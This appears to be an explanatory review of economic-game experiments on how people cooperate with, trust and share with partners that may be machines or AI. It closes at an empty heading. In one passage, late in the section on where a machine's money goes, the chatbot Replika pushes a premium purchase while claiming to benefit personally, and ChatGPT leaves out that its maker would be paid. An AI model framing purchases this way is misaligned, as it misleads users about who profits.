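# How doubt about whether a partner is human changes cooperation and fairness

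## The games and the kinds of doubt

People online often cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person or a computer program. Suppose a stranger on a website has £10 to divide with you and proposes to keep £7. You get £3 if you accept, but neither of you gets anything if you refuse. The screen doesn't show whether a person or a program chose that split, and your answer may well depend on which you think it was.

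Researchers study situations like this with short games for real money. They match strangers at random, keep them anonymous and often let them play only once, so that nobody can build a reputation or take revenge later. For most of these games, theory predicts precisely how players who care only about their own earnings will act, and people depart from that prediction, often by a lot. Regard and expectation explain much of the difference. Regard is how much a player cares about the partner's payoff and about fair treatment from that partner. Expectation is what a player believes the partner will do. Either could change with a machine partner, which here means any program that makes the other player's decision, from a fixed rule to a language model such as ChatGPT.

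### Games for two players

The £10 case is an ultimatum game. A proposer offers a split, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Both figures would be lower if responders wanted only money, because they would accept any positive amount and proposers who foresaw this would offer as little as possible. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. It also covers the dictator game, where the recipient has no say.

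A proposer can make a fair offer without being generous. Suppose a proposer dividing £10 thinks that half of all responders would refuse £2 and that none would refuse £4. Offering £2 would earn the proposer £4 on average (half of £8), while offering £4 would earn £6. Expectation alone is therefore enough to produce the £4 offer. The responder's choice is easier to interpret because the responder already knows the offer and has nothing left to predict. Refusing £3 must come from regard or a mistake. Inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, is one explanation for such a refusal.

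In the trust game, a sender starts with some money, commonly $10, and chooses how much to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver then sends back as much or as little as they like. If the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $7, the sender ends with $12 and the receiver with $8, so both gain. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender is left with $5. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) explain in *Trust Games and Beyond* that a selfish receiver keeps everything, and a selfish sender who expects this passes nothing.

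*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, in which the average sender gave up half of the endowment. *The determinants of trust* reports a slightly higher average, 6 units out of 10, from large representative samples in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Only 5% of those senders passed nothing, and receivers returned 34% of what they had available. With a multiplier of three, a sender needs a third of the tripled sum back to break even.

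The amount senders pass in the trust game reflects generosity as well as trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Cox in which senders passed $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 when the receiver could not send anything back. The $3.63 must have been a gift, since those senders could not expect a return. So more than half of what looks like trust in this experiment may be generosity, and the rest depends on the expectation of a return.

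In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), each player gets 5 units if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 8. Defecting therefore earns a player more whatever the partner does (8 against 5 if the partner cooperates, 3 against 1 if not), yet two defectors end up with less than two cooperators. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. It also requires 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation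 earns the most for the pair. The payoffs above narrowly meet this requirement, since 2R is 10 and T + S is 9.

How often people cooperate in this game varies with the payoffs and between samples. Gächter and colleagues had 1,609 online workers play it once each, under one of eight sets of payoffs, and between 47% and 64% cooperated. Among students at Nottingham, who played all eight versions, the range was 28% to 49%. Both groups cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. A report that half of all players cooperate with a machine therefore means little unless we know how often similar people cooperate with a human partner under the same payoffs.

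### Games for groups, and conditional cooperation

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, ran at the University of Bonn, each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common account. Every token in the account pays 0.4 to each of the four members, including those who gave nothing. With g for a player's own contribution, the payoff is

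20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A token that you keep is worth 1 to you. A token that you give is worth 0.4 to you and 1.6 to the group as a whole, including you. So for each token given, the giver loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6, whatever the others do. If all four players give all their tokens, each earns 32. If nobody gives, each earns 20. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. If only one player gives everything and the others give nothing, the giver earns 8 and the others earn 28 each. Players who care only about their own earnings would therefore give nothing. In the Bonn experiment, the 81 participants who knew that nobody in the group was allowed to use AI gave 9.53 of their 20 tokens on average. Contributions often decline when groups play many rounds.

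An average near half could hide large differences between players. To see them, researchers use the strategy method, in which a player states in advance a response to every possible move by the others. In the public goods game, each player first makes an ordinary contribution, then fills in a schedule of how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. A random draw then picks one member of each group whose schedule will count, while the ordinary contributions of the other three stand. Nobody knows beforehand whom the draw will pick, so any answer can cost real money.

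Most schedules slope upwards, meaning that the player contributes more when others contribute more. Atella-Suri and Kube classed 73% of those 81 participants as conditional cooperators because their contributions had a statistically significant positive correlation with the others' average. Another 12% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications of the original design, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and found the same broad pattern. Conditional cooperation predominates, free riding is frequent, and people who give a fixed positive amount regardless of others are very rare.

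This makes contributions depend heavily on beliefs. If a player matches the average she expects from the others, and something she hears about the group lowers that expectation from 10 tokens to 7, she gives 3 fewer tokens, even though she is just as willing to match as before. Doubt about who the others are can lower cooperation in this way without changing regard.

The strategy method also works in two-player games. Responders in an ultimatum game can name the lowest offer they would accept, and receivers in a trust game can say what they would return for each amount. But people may not answer hypothetical moves as they would real ones. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that under the strategy method, proposers offer more and responders are less willing to accept. For the trust game, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that some researchers argue the method leads to colder deliberation and reduces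 what receivers return, while others found no difference.

The weakest-link game looks similar on paper but removes the temptation to free-ride. In the Bonn version each of four players has 20 hours and puts some of them into a joint project, which pays every member 1.6 for each hour of the *lowest* contribution in the group:

20 − g + 1.6 × (the smallest of the four contributions).

If all four players put in 20 hours, each earns 32, and none of them could earn more by putting in less. If one puts in only 5, that player earns 23 and the other three get 8 each. Each player does best by matching the fewest hours that any of the others puts in. Any level is therefore stable if all four choose it, from zero, which is safe, to 20, which pays the most, but players have to guess what the others will do. Participants who knew that nobody could use AI put in 12.62 hours on average. Of the five games,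 this one depends most on what players expect of each other, since a player who cares only about money should still put in the full 20 hours if sure that the others will.

### What the player knows about the partner

Johnson and Mislin found that the amount people send in a trust game depends significantly on whether the counterpart is simulated. But experiments that pair people with programs differ considerably in what the players know about their partners, and applying results from one condition to another requires justification. A label is whatever the experimenter tells the player about whether the partner is a human or a machine, true or false. Disclosure is a truthful label that tells people their partner is a machine.

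| Kind of doubt | What the experimenter tells the player | Who in fact decides |
|---|---|---|
| Known machine | The partner is a machine | A program |
| Possible machine, stated probability | A program decides with, say, 30% probability | A person or a program, at that rate |
| Possible machine, no stated probability | The partner may be a person or a program | A person or a program |
| False label | The partner is a person, or the partner is a machine | The opposite |
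| Unannounced machine | Nothing about machines | A program |

Players who know their partner is a machine can be unsure only about how it will behave, so this condition is the natural comparison for the others. When players are told the probability that their partner is a machine, they can weigh the two cases, and researchers can check how they weighed them. When players aren't told, they make their own guess, and a finding that nothing changed is hard to interpret. They may not have cared whether the partner was a machine, or they may have cared a good deal but assumed it was a person. Researchers can tell which only by asking players what they guessed.

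False labels let a researcher hold the partner's behaviour fixed and vary only the player's belief about what the partner is, but they require deceiving people. When a machine partner is unannounced, a player may take it for a person without any doubt. This is one form of misattribution, which means crediting a machine's behaviour to humans or a human's to machines. The opposite mistake can occur in a game between two people, where a player who has met enough bots elsewhere may suspect that the partner is one.

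### What the machine is doing there

In the earlier example, a stranger keeps £7 and offers you £3. If the stranger is a program playing for itself, no person receives the £7, and refusing costs only you money. If a program chose the split on behalf of a person who will receive the money, called its beneficiary, refusing costs that person £7, though they may have had no say in the offer. If the stranger is a person who asked a program for advice and then decided, that person is responsible for the split and profits from it, and the program is not a machine partner in the strict sense.

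Dvorak and colleagues studied machines with a beneficiary: ChatGPT made the choice and a real participant took the payoff. The arrangement is older than language models. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a brain-imaging study by Aimone and colleagues in which senders in a trust game played 41 rounds against people and 41 against choices that a computer generated at random, with another person collecting the receiver's money in the computer rounds too. The sender's generosity has an object in both cases, but only a person can betray the sender's trust. (The human receivers had made their choices in advance. That does not turn them into machine partners, since the computer only passed on what a person had decided.)

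Some beneficiaries choose to let the machine decide, and others have no choice. In some of Dvorak and colleagues' conditions, ChatGPT took over at random; in others, participants could hand the decision over to it. Delegation is opaque when the other player does not learn that it happened. That player faces a possible machine if the instructions say delegation is allowed, and an unannounced one if they never mention the option.

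In a study of AI advice, Atella-Suri and Kube told one set of participants, who were not allowed to use AI themselves, that some members of their group might be using it to help them decide. People still made every final decision. Participants weren't told how likely it was that others were using AI, and some groups may have had no one who did. The doubt here is about what influenced a person's choice, which is weaker than doubt about whether the partner is a person.

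### Hard cases

Suppose the stranger asks a chatbot what to offer, copies the reply into the message box and sends it. If the stranger read the number and chose to keep it when they could have changed it, a person decided on a machine's advice. If the stranger pasted the reply without considering it, a program decided and the stranger benefits from the decision. If the stranger had already settled on £7 and used the chatbot only for the wording, the partner is human, even if the message sounds like a machine's. The recipient reads the same words in each case, but the cases differ in how much thought the stranger gave to the number. In practice, people probably often move between these cases from one message to the next.

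In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, only opaque delegation left players in doubt about whether a person or ChatGPT had decided for the other side, because they had to give one answer for both cases. Under random takeover, ChatGPT replaced the participant with a probability of 50%, but the player on the other side gave two answers, one in case a person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. The experimenters applied whichever fitted, so the player knew which kind of partner each answer was for, even though the takeover was random. The same was true under open delegation.

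Asking people for both answers side by side may also suggest that the difference should matter. Gächter and colleagues raise this concern about their own prisoner's dilemmas, and their data partly support it. A higher temptation to defect lowered cooperation among people who played all eight versions, but had no significant effect among people who played only one. Practice with the game could also explain this result.

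The last case depends on how the instructions describe the partner. If an experimenter has volunteers play against a program and calls it "another person", that is a false label. If the instructions say "the other player", the program is an unannounced machine, since a player can be a person or a program. Many people would take "the other participant" to mean a human, though it doesn't strictly mean that, and the only way to find out how the volunteers understood it is to ask them.

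## Fairness toward a partner without intentions or needs

A responder who refuses £3 out of £10 may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, or may be angry that the proposer chose to keep £7. A player who gives money away may care about the person who gets it. With a human partner, several of these motives can affect one decision, and they are hard to tell apart. This is easier when the player knows the partner is a machine, because a program can make a bad offer without meaning harm, and there may be nobody who receives its earnings.

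### Dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, model fairness purely as inequality aversion. If a player earns x and the partner earns y, the player's utility is

x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

Here a is the weight on being behind and b is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so b is no larger than a. They also keep b between 0 and 1, since a player with b = 1 would throw away a pound just to reduce their lead. A selfish player has a = b = 0.

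The formula gives the lowest offer that a responder will accept. Suppose the proposer offers s out of 10, with s below 5. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 10 − s, the responder is behind by 10 − 2s, and the responder's utility is s − a(10 − 2s). Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is equal and worth zero. So the responder accepts when

s − a(10 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ 10a/(1 + 2a).

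With a = 1 the threshold is 3.33, so this responder refuses £3. With a = 0.5 it is 2.50, and with a = 4 it is 4.44. The threshold never reaches 5, however much the responder hates being behind. Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30% of people have a = 0, 30% have a = 0.5, 30% have a = 1 and 10% have a = 4. They chose these numbers to match the rejections in earlier ultimatum games, so they aren't independent evidence for the theory.

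The other weight, b, matters when the player is ahead. A dictator who passes on £1 loses £1 and narrows the gap by £2, which is worthwhile only if b is above 0.5. In the Bonn public goods game, where each token returns 0.4 to its giver, a player with b above 0.6 may contribute, but only if enough of the others do. Dislike of inequality is therefore one possible explanation for conditional cooperation.

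To apply the formula to a machine partner, we need a value for y, but Fehr and Schmidt leave open whose earnings people compare with their own. If a beneficiary collects the machine's £7, then y is 7 and the threshold is the same as for a human proposer. If the responder thinks nobody gets the £7, then y is 0. Accepting £3 then doesn't put the responder behind anyone, so they should accept any positive offer. The theory's prediction depends heavily on where the money goes, regardless of who or what chose the split. A responder who only suspects a machine would presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

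### Anger at an unkind choice

Other economists, starting with Matthew Rabin, have built theories in which people reward kind intentions and punish unkind ones. In these theories, people judge a move partly by what the other player could have done instead. Dice can't choose, so they can't be unkind, and nobody would be expected to punish a bad roll, even if another person profits from it.

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, tested this with the ultimatum game. In one condition the proposer chose the offer. In another a random device set it, and responders knew that the proposer was not to blame. Some responders refused unequal offers in both conditions, but the lowest offer they would accept was significantly higher when a person had chosen it. Fehr and Schmidt concede that *a*, their measure of how much someone dislikes being behind, can't be the same in both situations.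 They suggest that in an ordinary game it combines this dislike with a wish to punish bad intentions, which people infer from unequal offers.

In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) found two faults in Blount's design. Responders who faced a human proposer also had to decide what they would offer as proposers, while responders who faced the random device did not. In one condition the proposers did not exist, and some participants may have guessed this.

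Their own experiment used 112 students in Zurich and a game in which players can help or harm each other. Players A and B each start with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. A can give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6 points from B. B can then reward A by giving A points, or sanction A by spending points, each of which takes three from A. In one condition, A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter determined A's move by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of B, using probabilities copied from people's choices in an earlier experiment. B players in both conditions saw those probabilities, so different expectations could not explain different responses.

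When A chose to take 6 points, B players cut A's income by 8.09 points on average, compared with 1.43 when the dice dictated the same move. A gift of 6 points earned A 6.55 points in return if A had chosen it and 1.39 if the dice had. No B player behaved selfishly throughout when A chose, compared with 30% when the dice did. In a line that Falk and colleagues fitted to all the responses, each extra point from A raised B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose and by about 0.3 when the dice did. The response to unintended moves was therefore roughly a quarter as strong, and it was only weakly significant in this test.

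This result counts against a theory based on inequality alone. After A takes 6, A has 18 points and B has 6. If B spends one point on a sanction, A loses three and the gap shrinks by two, which is worthwhile for anyone with a above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people are in this group. Yet when the dice made the move, at least three quarters of B players imposed no sanction. However, B players answered under the strategy method, and people who would be angry at an actual bad roll may not be angry when they only imagine one. If so, the experiment overstates the effect of intention.

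Falk and colleagues also describe earlier ultimatum games in which the proposer had only two options, one of which was always to keep 8 points and offer 2. Responders refused that offer 44% of the time when the alternative was an equal split, and 9% of the time when the alternative was to keep all 10. The offer was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the proposer had passed up. People can also refuse when refusing makes inequality worse. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gives up their own share while the proposer keeps theirs. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, fifteen people played this game in a brain scanner and turned down about 45% of unfair offers. Anger or pride could explain these refusals, but inequality aversion can't.

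Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, compared people with computers directly. Nineteen responders first met ten people who they thought would be their partners. Inside a scanner, each then received ten offers under those people's names and photographs and ten under a picture of a computer. Both sets contained five equal splits of $10, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. Responders refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60% of the $1 offers that they attributed to people, significantly more in each case than when the same offer came from the computer. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity than those from the computer in the anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to anger and disgust.

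The offers attributed to people actually came from a fixed schedule, though Sanfey and colleagues say that nobody voiced suspicion afterwards. Their comparison also changes several things at once, which is a bigger problem for the present question. The computer had no intention, but it also had no face, the responders hadn't just met it, and Sanfey and colleagues mention nobody who would collect its $8. A responder may accept $2 from a computer because the offer doesn't make them angry, or because they see nobody who would end up with more than they do. The Zurich experiment is better evidence about intention, even though it involved no machine partner, because a real student kept the money that the dice awarded.

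### Giving when nobody can gain

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, interpreted giving to computers as confusion rather than regard for the machine. They wanted to know how much of the giving in public goods games comes from kindness and how much from failure to understand the game. They reasoned that when the other players are computers, no other person benefits, so whatever people still give must be a mistake.

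In Houser and Kurzban's game, each player had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A player earned one cent for each token kept, while each token contributed earned half a cent for each of the four group members. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played in groups of four people, and another 32 each played with three computers. Houser and Kurzban told the students playing with computers that their decisions would not affect what the computers contributed, and showed them the computers' total contribution before each choice. Students playing with people contributed 52.8% of their tokens, and those playing with computers contributed 28.6%. Houser and Kurzban divide the second figure by the first and attribute about 54% of contributions in the all-human groups to confusion.

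That percentage is accurate only if confusion was equally common in both conditions. Confusion may have been rarer with computers, because players who already know the others' total can more easily see that contributing loses them money. In that case, 54% is too low. But Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that some players may have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions. Any of these would make 54% too high.

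Contributions to groups with computers fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while contributions to groups of people fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban infer that players gradually understood the game, and that this explains all of the decline among people. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment also titled *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, withheld the information players needed to understand the game. They found that learning in this confused state accounts for 41% of the change in contributions over time, which they treat as a lower bound.

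The objection also applies to conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, report that people divide into the same types when they play with computers, and argue that misunderstanding can look like cooperation. Giving more when others give more is therefore weak evidence that a player cares about them. But confusion may not be the only explanation. Someone who is used to matching other people's contributions might match a computer's out of habit, even if they understand the payoffs. We can't tell that habit from an error by looking at contributions alone. In either case, we learn little about people's concern for others from what they give to a known machine unless we can compare it with what they give when somebody benefits.

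### Who receives the machine's money

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) compared how people divide money with human and machine partners. In the online experiment, 899 Americans each had either a human or a machine as a partner. Those with a machine were either given one of four accounts of where its earnings would go or told nothing about this. Each participant made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one better for themselves and one better for the partner, and one randomly chosen decision counted for payment. Some played a dictator game, while others played a version in which the partner moved first and could have ended the game by taking a fixed division.

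| Partner, and who receives its money | Generous choices | Weight on the partner's money when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human, who keeps it | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine; another participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine; its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine; no information | 14.5% | about 0 |
| Machine; the machine itself | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Machine; nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |

A person receives the money in each of the first two rows, so the drop from 29.9% to 24.3% shows the effect of putting a machine in between. Removing the recipient as well lowers generosity to 9.4%. By this calculation, the missing recipient accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference between a human partner and a machine that earns for nobody. Naming another participant as the recipient produced about 1.7 times as many generous choices as not mentioning a recipient. *Sample Project*, the Max Planck Institute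 for Human Development's summary of the same experiment, reports that in the dictator game, taken by itself, naming a recipient almost doubled people's willingness to share.

It made no significant difference whether the recipient was the programmer or someone who had no part in the task. The programmer had done some work for the money, which might have led people to favour them, but was also one of the experimenters, who kept the payments for the research budget. Participants may have felt at least as much sympathy for another online worker.

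When the generous option cost participants money without increasing the total, only 3–5% chose it if their partner was a machine and no human received the money. These choices look much like the confusion Houser and Kurzban described, and von Schenk and colleagues attributed them to confusion or to concern about what the experimenter would think.

The last column gives b from Fehr and Schmidt's formula. For a player who is ahead, x − b(x − y) equals (1 − b)x + by, so b is the weight on the partner's money. With b at 0.35, a participant would give up about 53p to get a human partner another £1. The figure is about 31p when the partner is a machine but a human receives its money, and close to nothing when there is no human recipient.

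The same rearrangement for a player who is behind gives the partner's money a weight of −a. Von Schenk and colleagues estimated that weight at −0.07 for human partners and between −0.12 and 0.04 for machines. They conclude, correctly, that people dislike being behind a machine as much as being behind a person. On average, though, participants seem to have hardly minded either. An a of 0.07 implies a responder who would accept 61p out of £10, far less than many real responders demand. This gap fits the idea that much of the apparent dislike of being behind in an ultimatum game is anger at the proposer. However, an average can hide a minority who care a lot. Von Schenk and colleagues also found no anger in their own games, where participants still put a small positive weight on a human partner's money after an unkind first move.

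Evidence from work tasks also points to a difference in envy. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people who worked with robots performed worse than people who worked with other people under the same financial incentives. The shortfall was larger when the team shared its pay, which they attribute to a lack of altruism toward robots and a lack of social pressure from them. When workers were paid by the piece, a lack of envy played the crucial role. Perhaps people work harder to catch up with a person than with a robot, which would be hard to detect in a single choice between two sums of money.

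Von Schenk and colleagues also sorted participants into types, and classed 11% as "spiteful" with a human partner and 55% with a machine whose money went to nobody. The label is misleading for the machine condition, because participants who took more for themselves weren't hurting anyone, and few of them gave up their own money to reduce the machine's imaginary earnings.

### What people assume when told nothing

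Participants who got no information about the machine's earnings behaved almost exactly like those who learned that the machine would keep its earnings. Afterwards, 41.9% said they thought nobody received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18.2% of them gave that answer. Among these readers, 21.4% thought the experimenter kept the money, compared with 3.8% of the participants.

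Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believe what suits them, because it is easier to be selfish if nobody loses by it. The difference in beliefs between players and readers is good evidence of some self-serving thinking. But players reported their beliefs after choosing, so they may have formed them afterwards as an excuse. In that case, telling people the truth beforehand might change their behaviour less than the difference in beliefs suggests. Sharing was more common when a recipient was named, so information does matter, but we can't tell from this how much of the effect came from correcting a convenient belief.

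Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine partners and found that 132 said nothing about the machine's earnings. In 14 the machine supposedly earned the money for itself, in five nobody earned it, in seven it went to an uninvolved person, and in two it went to the programmer. Suppose that one laboratory tells its participants nothing and finds 14% generous choices toward machines, while another names a recipient and finds 24%. The whole difference could come from that one sentence in the instructions, even if it looks like the result of a more likeable machine in the second laboratory.

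Experiments such as Sanfey and colleagues' don't predict how people respond when ChatGPT plays for a real participant, as it did in Dvorak and colleagues' study. The responder may then accept a bad offer out of concern for that participant, or refuse it because they dislike earning less than the participant. The responder's anger depends on whether they blame the participant for what ChatGPT did, which is more reasonable if the participant chose to delegate than if ChatGPT replaced them at random.

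People don't seem to believe that machines need money in their own right. Von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that machines need or desire money. The average was 25.8, compared with 82.6 for humans. Agreement was higher, at 64.6, that machines can be programmed to behave as if they desire money. Outside the laboratory, the company that runs a machine usually collects the money it earns, but users may not hear about this. When von Schenk and colleagues asked the companion chatbot Replika whether to buy its premium version, it encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT replied that such payments did not benefit it personally, but did not mention that OpenAI would receive them.

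## What people expect a machine to do

A player who defects against a machine may be pessimistic and expect the machine to defect too. Or the player may expect it to cooperate and see nothing wrong with exploiting that, even though this leaves the machine worse off. We can't tell which is true from the choice alone.

The difference matters for anyone who wants people to cooperate with machines. Evidence that a machine reliably cooperates should make people cooperate more if they were pessimistic about what it would do, but could make them cooperate less if they are ready to exploit it.

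### Asking for a prediction as well as a choice

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations through nine experiments with 1,975 online workers in the United States. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 70 points each and two defectors earned 30 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Participants made their own choice and predicted their partner's. The program cooperated as often as people had cooperated with each other, so participants had no good reason to expect it to cooperate less.

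One hundred participants played with a human and 101 with the program. This table counts them by prediction and choice:

| | Participant cooperates | Participant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects cooperation** | Human partner: 42; machine: 28 | Human partner: 17; machine: 24 |
| **Expects defection** | Human partner: 7; machine: 8 | Human partner: 34; machine: 41 |

Participants who defected even though they expected cooperation were exploiting their partner. Defection is harder to interpret among those who expected their partner to defect, because some would have cooperated with a partner they trusted and others would have defected anyway. In a game played once, a player who cares only about money defects whatever they expect their partner to do, so expecting defection can lower cooperation only among people who would cooperate if they thought their partner would too.

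49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with the program. Expectations differed less, with 59% expecting a human to cooperate and 52% expecting the program to, which is not a significant difference. Among participants who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the program. If participants facing the program had kept their slightly lower expectations but acted on them as those facing a human did, about 45% would have cooperated. By this calculation, lower expectations account for roughly 4 of the 13 points between human and machine partners, and the other 9 arise because people cooperated less with a machine even when they expected the same of it.

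This split is rough, since it rests on about 100 people per group. Karpus and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which let a smaller drop in cooperation count as significant. And participants may have adjusted their predictions to excuse their choices, much as von Schenk and colleagues' participants seem to have chosen convenient beliefs about where a machine's money went. Someone who defects against a person can feel better by claiming to have expected the same, and needs that excuse less with a machine. If so, the table understates how many people exploited a human. Karpus and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate predictions, because they worried that players would insure themselves by cooperating and then betting on defection. Somewhat reassuringly, asking for the prediction before or after the choice did not affect what people chose.

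### Partners who have already cooperated

A game with turns avoids the problem, because the player who moves last doesn't have to predict what the other will do. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could split the points equally, with 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. 75% of second players chose the equal split when a human had trusted them, compared with 34% when a machine had. Pessimism can't explain this gap, since the second players knew that their partner had already cooperated.

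People readily relied on machines when it was in their own interest. As first players, 78% left the decision to a machine and 74% left it to a human. In another game, which Karpus and colleagues designed, participants first had to count on the partner's kindness and could later repay it. Of those who reached the last move, 43% shared equally with a human and 22% with a machine. The rest kept $2 and left the partner nothing. Those who did this to a machine reported less guilt than those who did it to a person.

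In the game of chicken, 69% of people cooperated with a human and 56% with a machine. Pessimism about machines would tend to have the opposite effect. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players in this game, so someone who expects defection and cares only about money should cooperate.

In the stag hunt, 80% of people cooperated with the machine, not significantly fewer than the 86% who cooperated with a human, so people did not simply want to beat the machine. A player who mainly wanted to come out ahead would defect on a cooperator, earning 50 points instead of 100 in order to leave the partner with nothing.

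Karpus and colleagues told participants in these games that the AI was being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do, which may have encouraged them to expect human levels of cooperation. But participants in a later version without this description didn't expect less of the machine than of a human either, and they still exploited it in the trust game. The previous section showed that people share less when they think nobody receives a machine's money, but participants who learned that the machine's earnings would go to the institution it represented exploited it too. People may sympathize less with an institution than with an individual, so this result doesn't show how they would treat a machine that earns money for a particular person.

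Upadhyaya and Galizzi (2023), in *In bot we trust?*, repeated the trust game with 539 online participants, all of whom played second and knew that their partner had trusted them. The equal split was chosen by 58% with a human partner and 42% with a machine. This gap is less than half the size of the American one, but it is in the same direction and comes from a larger sample. Upadhyaya and Galizzi did not tell participants who would receive the machine's earnings, so some of the gap may reflect a belief that nobody would.

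They also tested whether some kinds of people treat machines worse than others do. Participants who scored higher on honesty and humility returned trust more often, by about 11 percentage points for each point on a five-point scale, but this was equally true with humans and machines. None of the four personality traits they measured significantly changed the gap between how participants treated humans and machines. General attitudes to AI had no significant effect either, so people who think well of AI may still exploit it.

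In games played once, low regard for machines explains the lower cooperation with them better than pessimism about what they will do. The prisoner's dilemma alone would be weak evidence for this, but the trust games show a larger gap in cooperation, and their design rules out pessimism as an explanation.

### Where the gap is small

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared their choices with those of the earlier American participants.

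| | Japan: human partner | Japan: machine | US: human partner | US: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player returns trust | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Neither difference within Japan is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to support Karpus and colleagues' conclusion that people there do not exploit machines. The trust game result is compatible with anything from no gap to one of about 25 points. The evidence does support a smaller gap in Japan than in the United States in the trust game, but the difference between the countries was not significant in the prisoner's dilemma.

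Japanese participants treated machines better than Americans did, but expectations don't explain the difference. Across both games, 57% of Japanese participants expected a machine to cooperate, compared with 63% of Americans. Guilt is a more likely explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. However, people gave these ratings after seeing the outcome, and the two groups came from different online labour markets about two years apart, so they may have differed in more than nationality.

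Similar cooperation rates can also hide different motives. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) asked 402 people in the UK to play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Eight of these partners were labelled with a gender and as either human or AI. Participants cooperated in 50.7% of rounds with supposed humans and 47.8% of rounds with AI, which is not a significant difference. But participants who defected had expected their partner to cooperate in 29.9% of cases with supposed humans and 41.1% of cases with AI.

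Exploitation, meaning defection by people who expected their partner to cooperate, rose from about 15% of all choices with humans to about 21% with AI. Defection by people who expected their partner to defect fell from about 35% to 31%. Because the two changes partly cancelled out, an experimenter who recorded only choices would have found almost no difference between human and AI partners.

Gender labels had a much larger effect on cooperation than the AI label did. Participants cooperated with 58.6% of partners labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male, whether human or AI. Of those who defected on a partner labelled male, 82% expected that partner to defect. So changing people's expectations can greatly affect cooperation in this game, but the label "AI bot" didn't change them much.

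There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Bazazi and colleagues generated every partner's moves at random, including those of partners they called human, and they acknowledge that meeting so many partners in quick succession may have made participants suspicious. If some participants doubted that the humans were real, the experiment would understate how differently people treat humans and machines. In their statistical tests, the researchers also treated one person's choices as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

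### Expectations of language models

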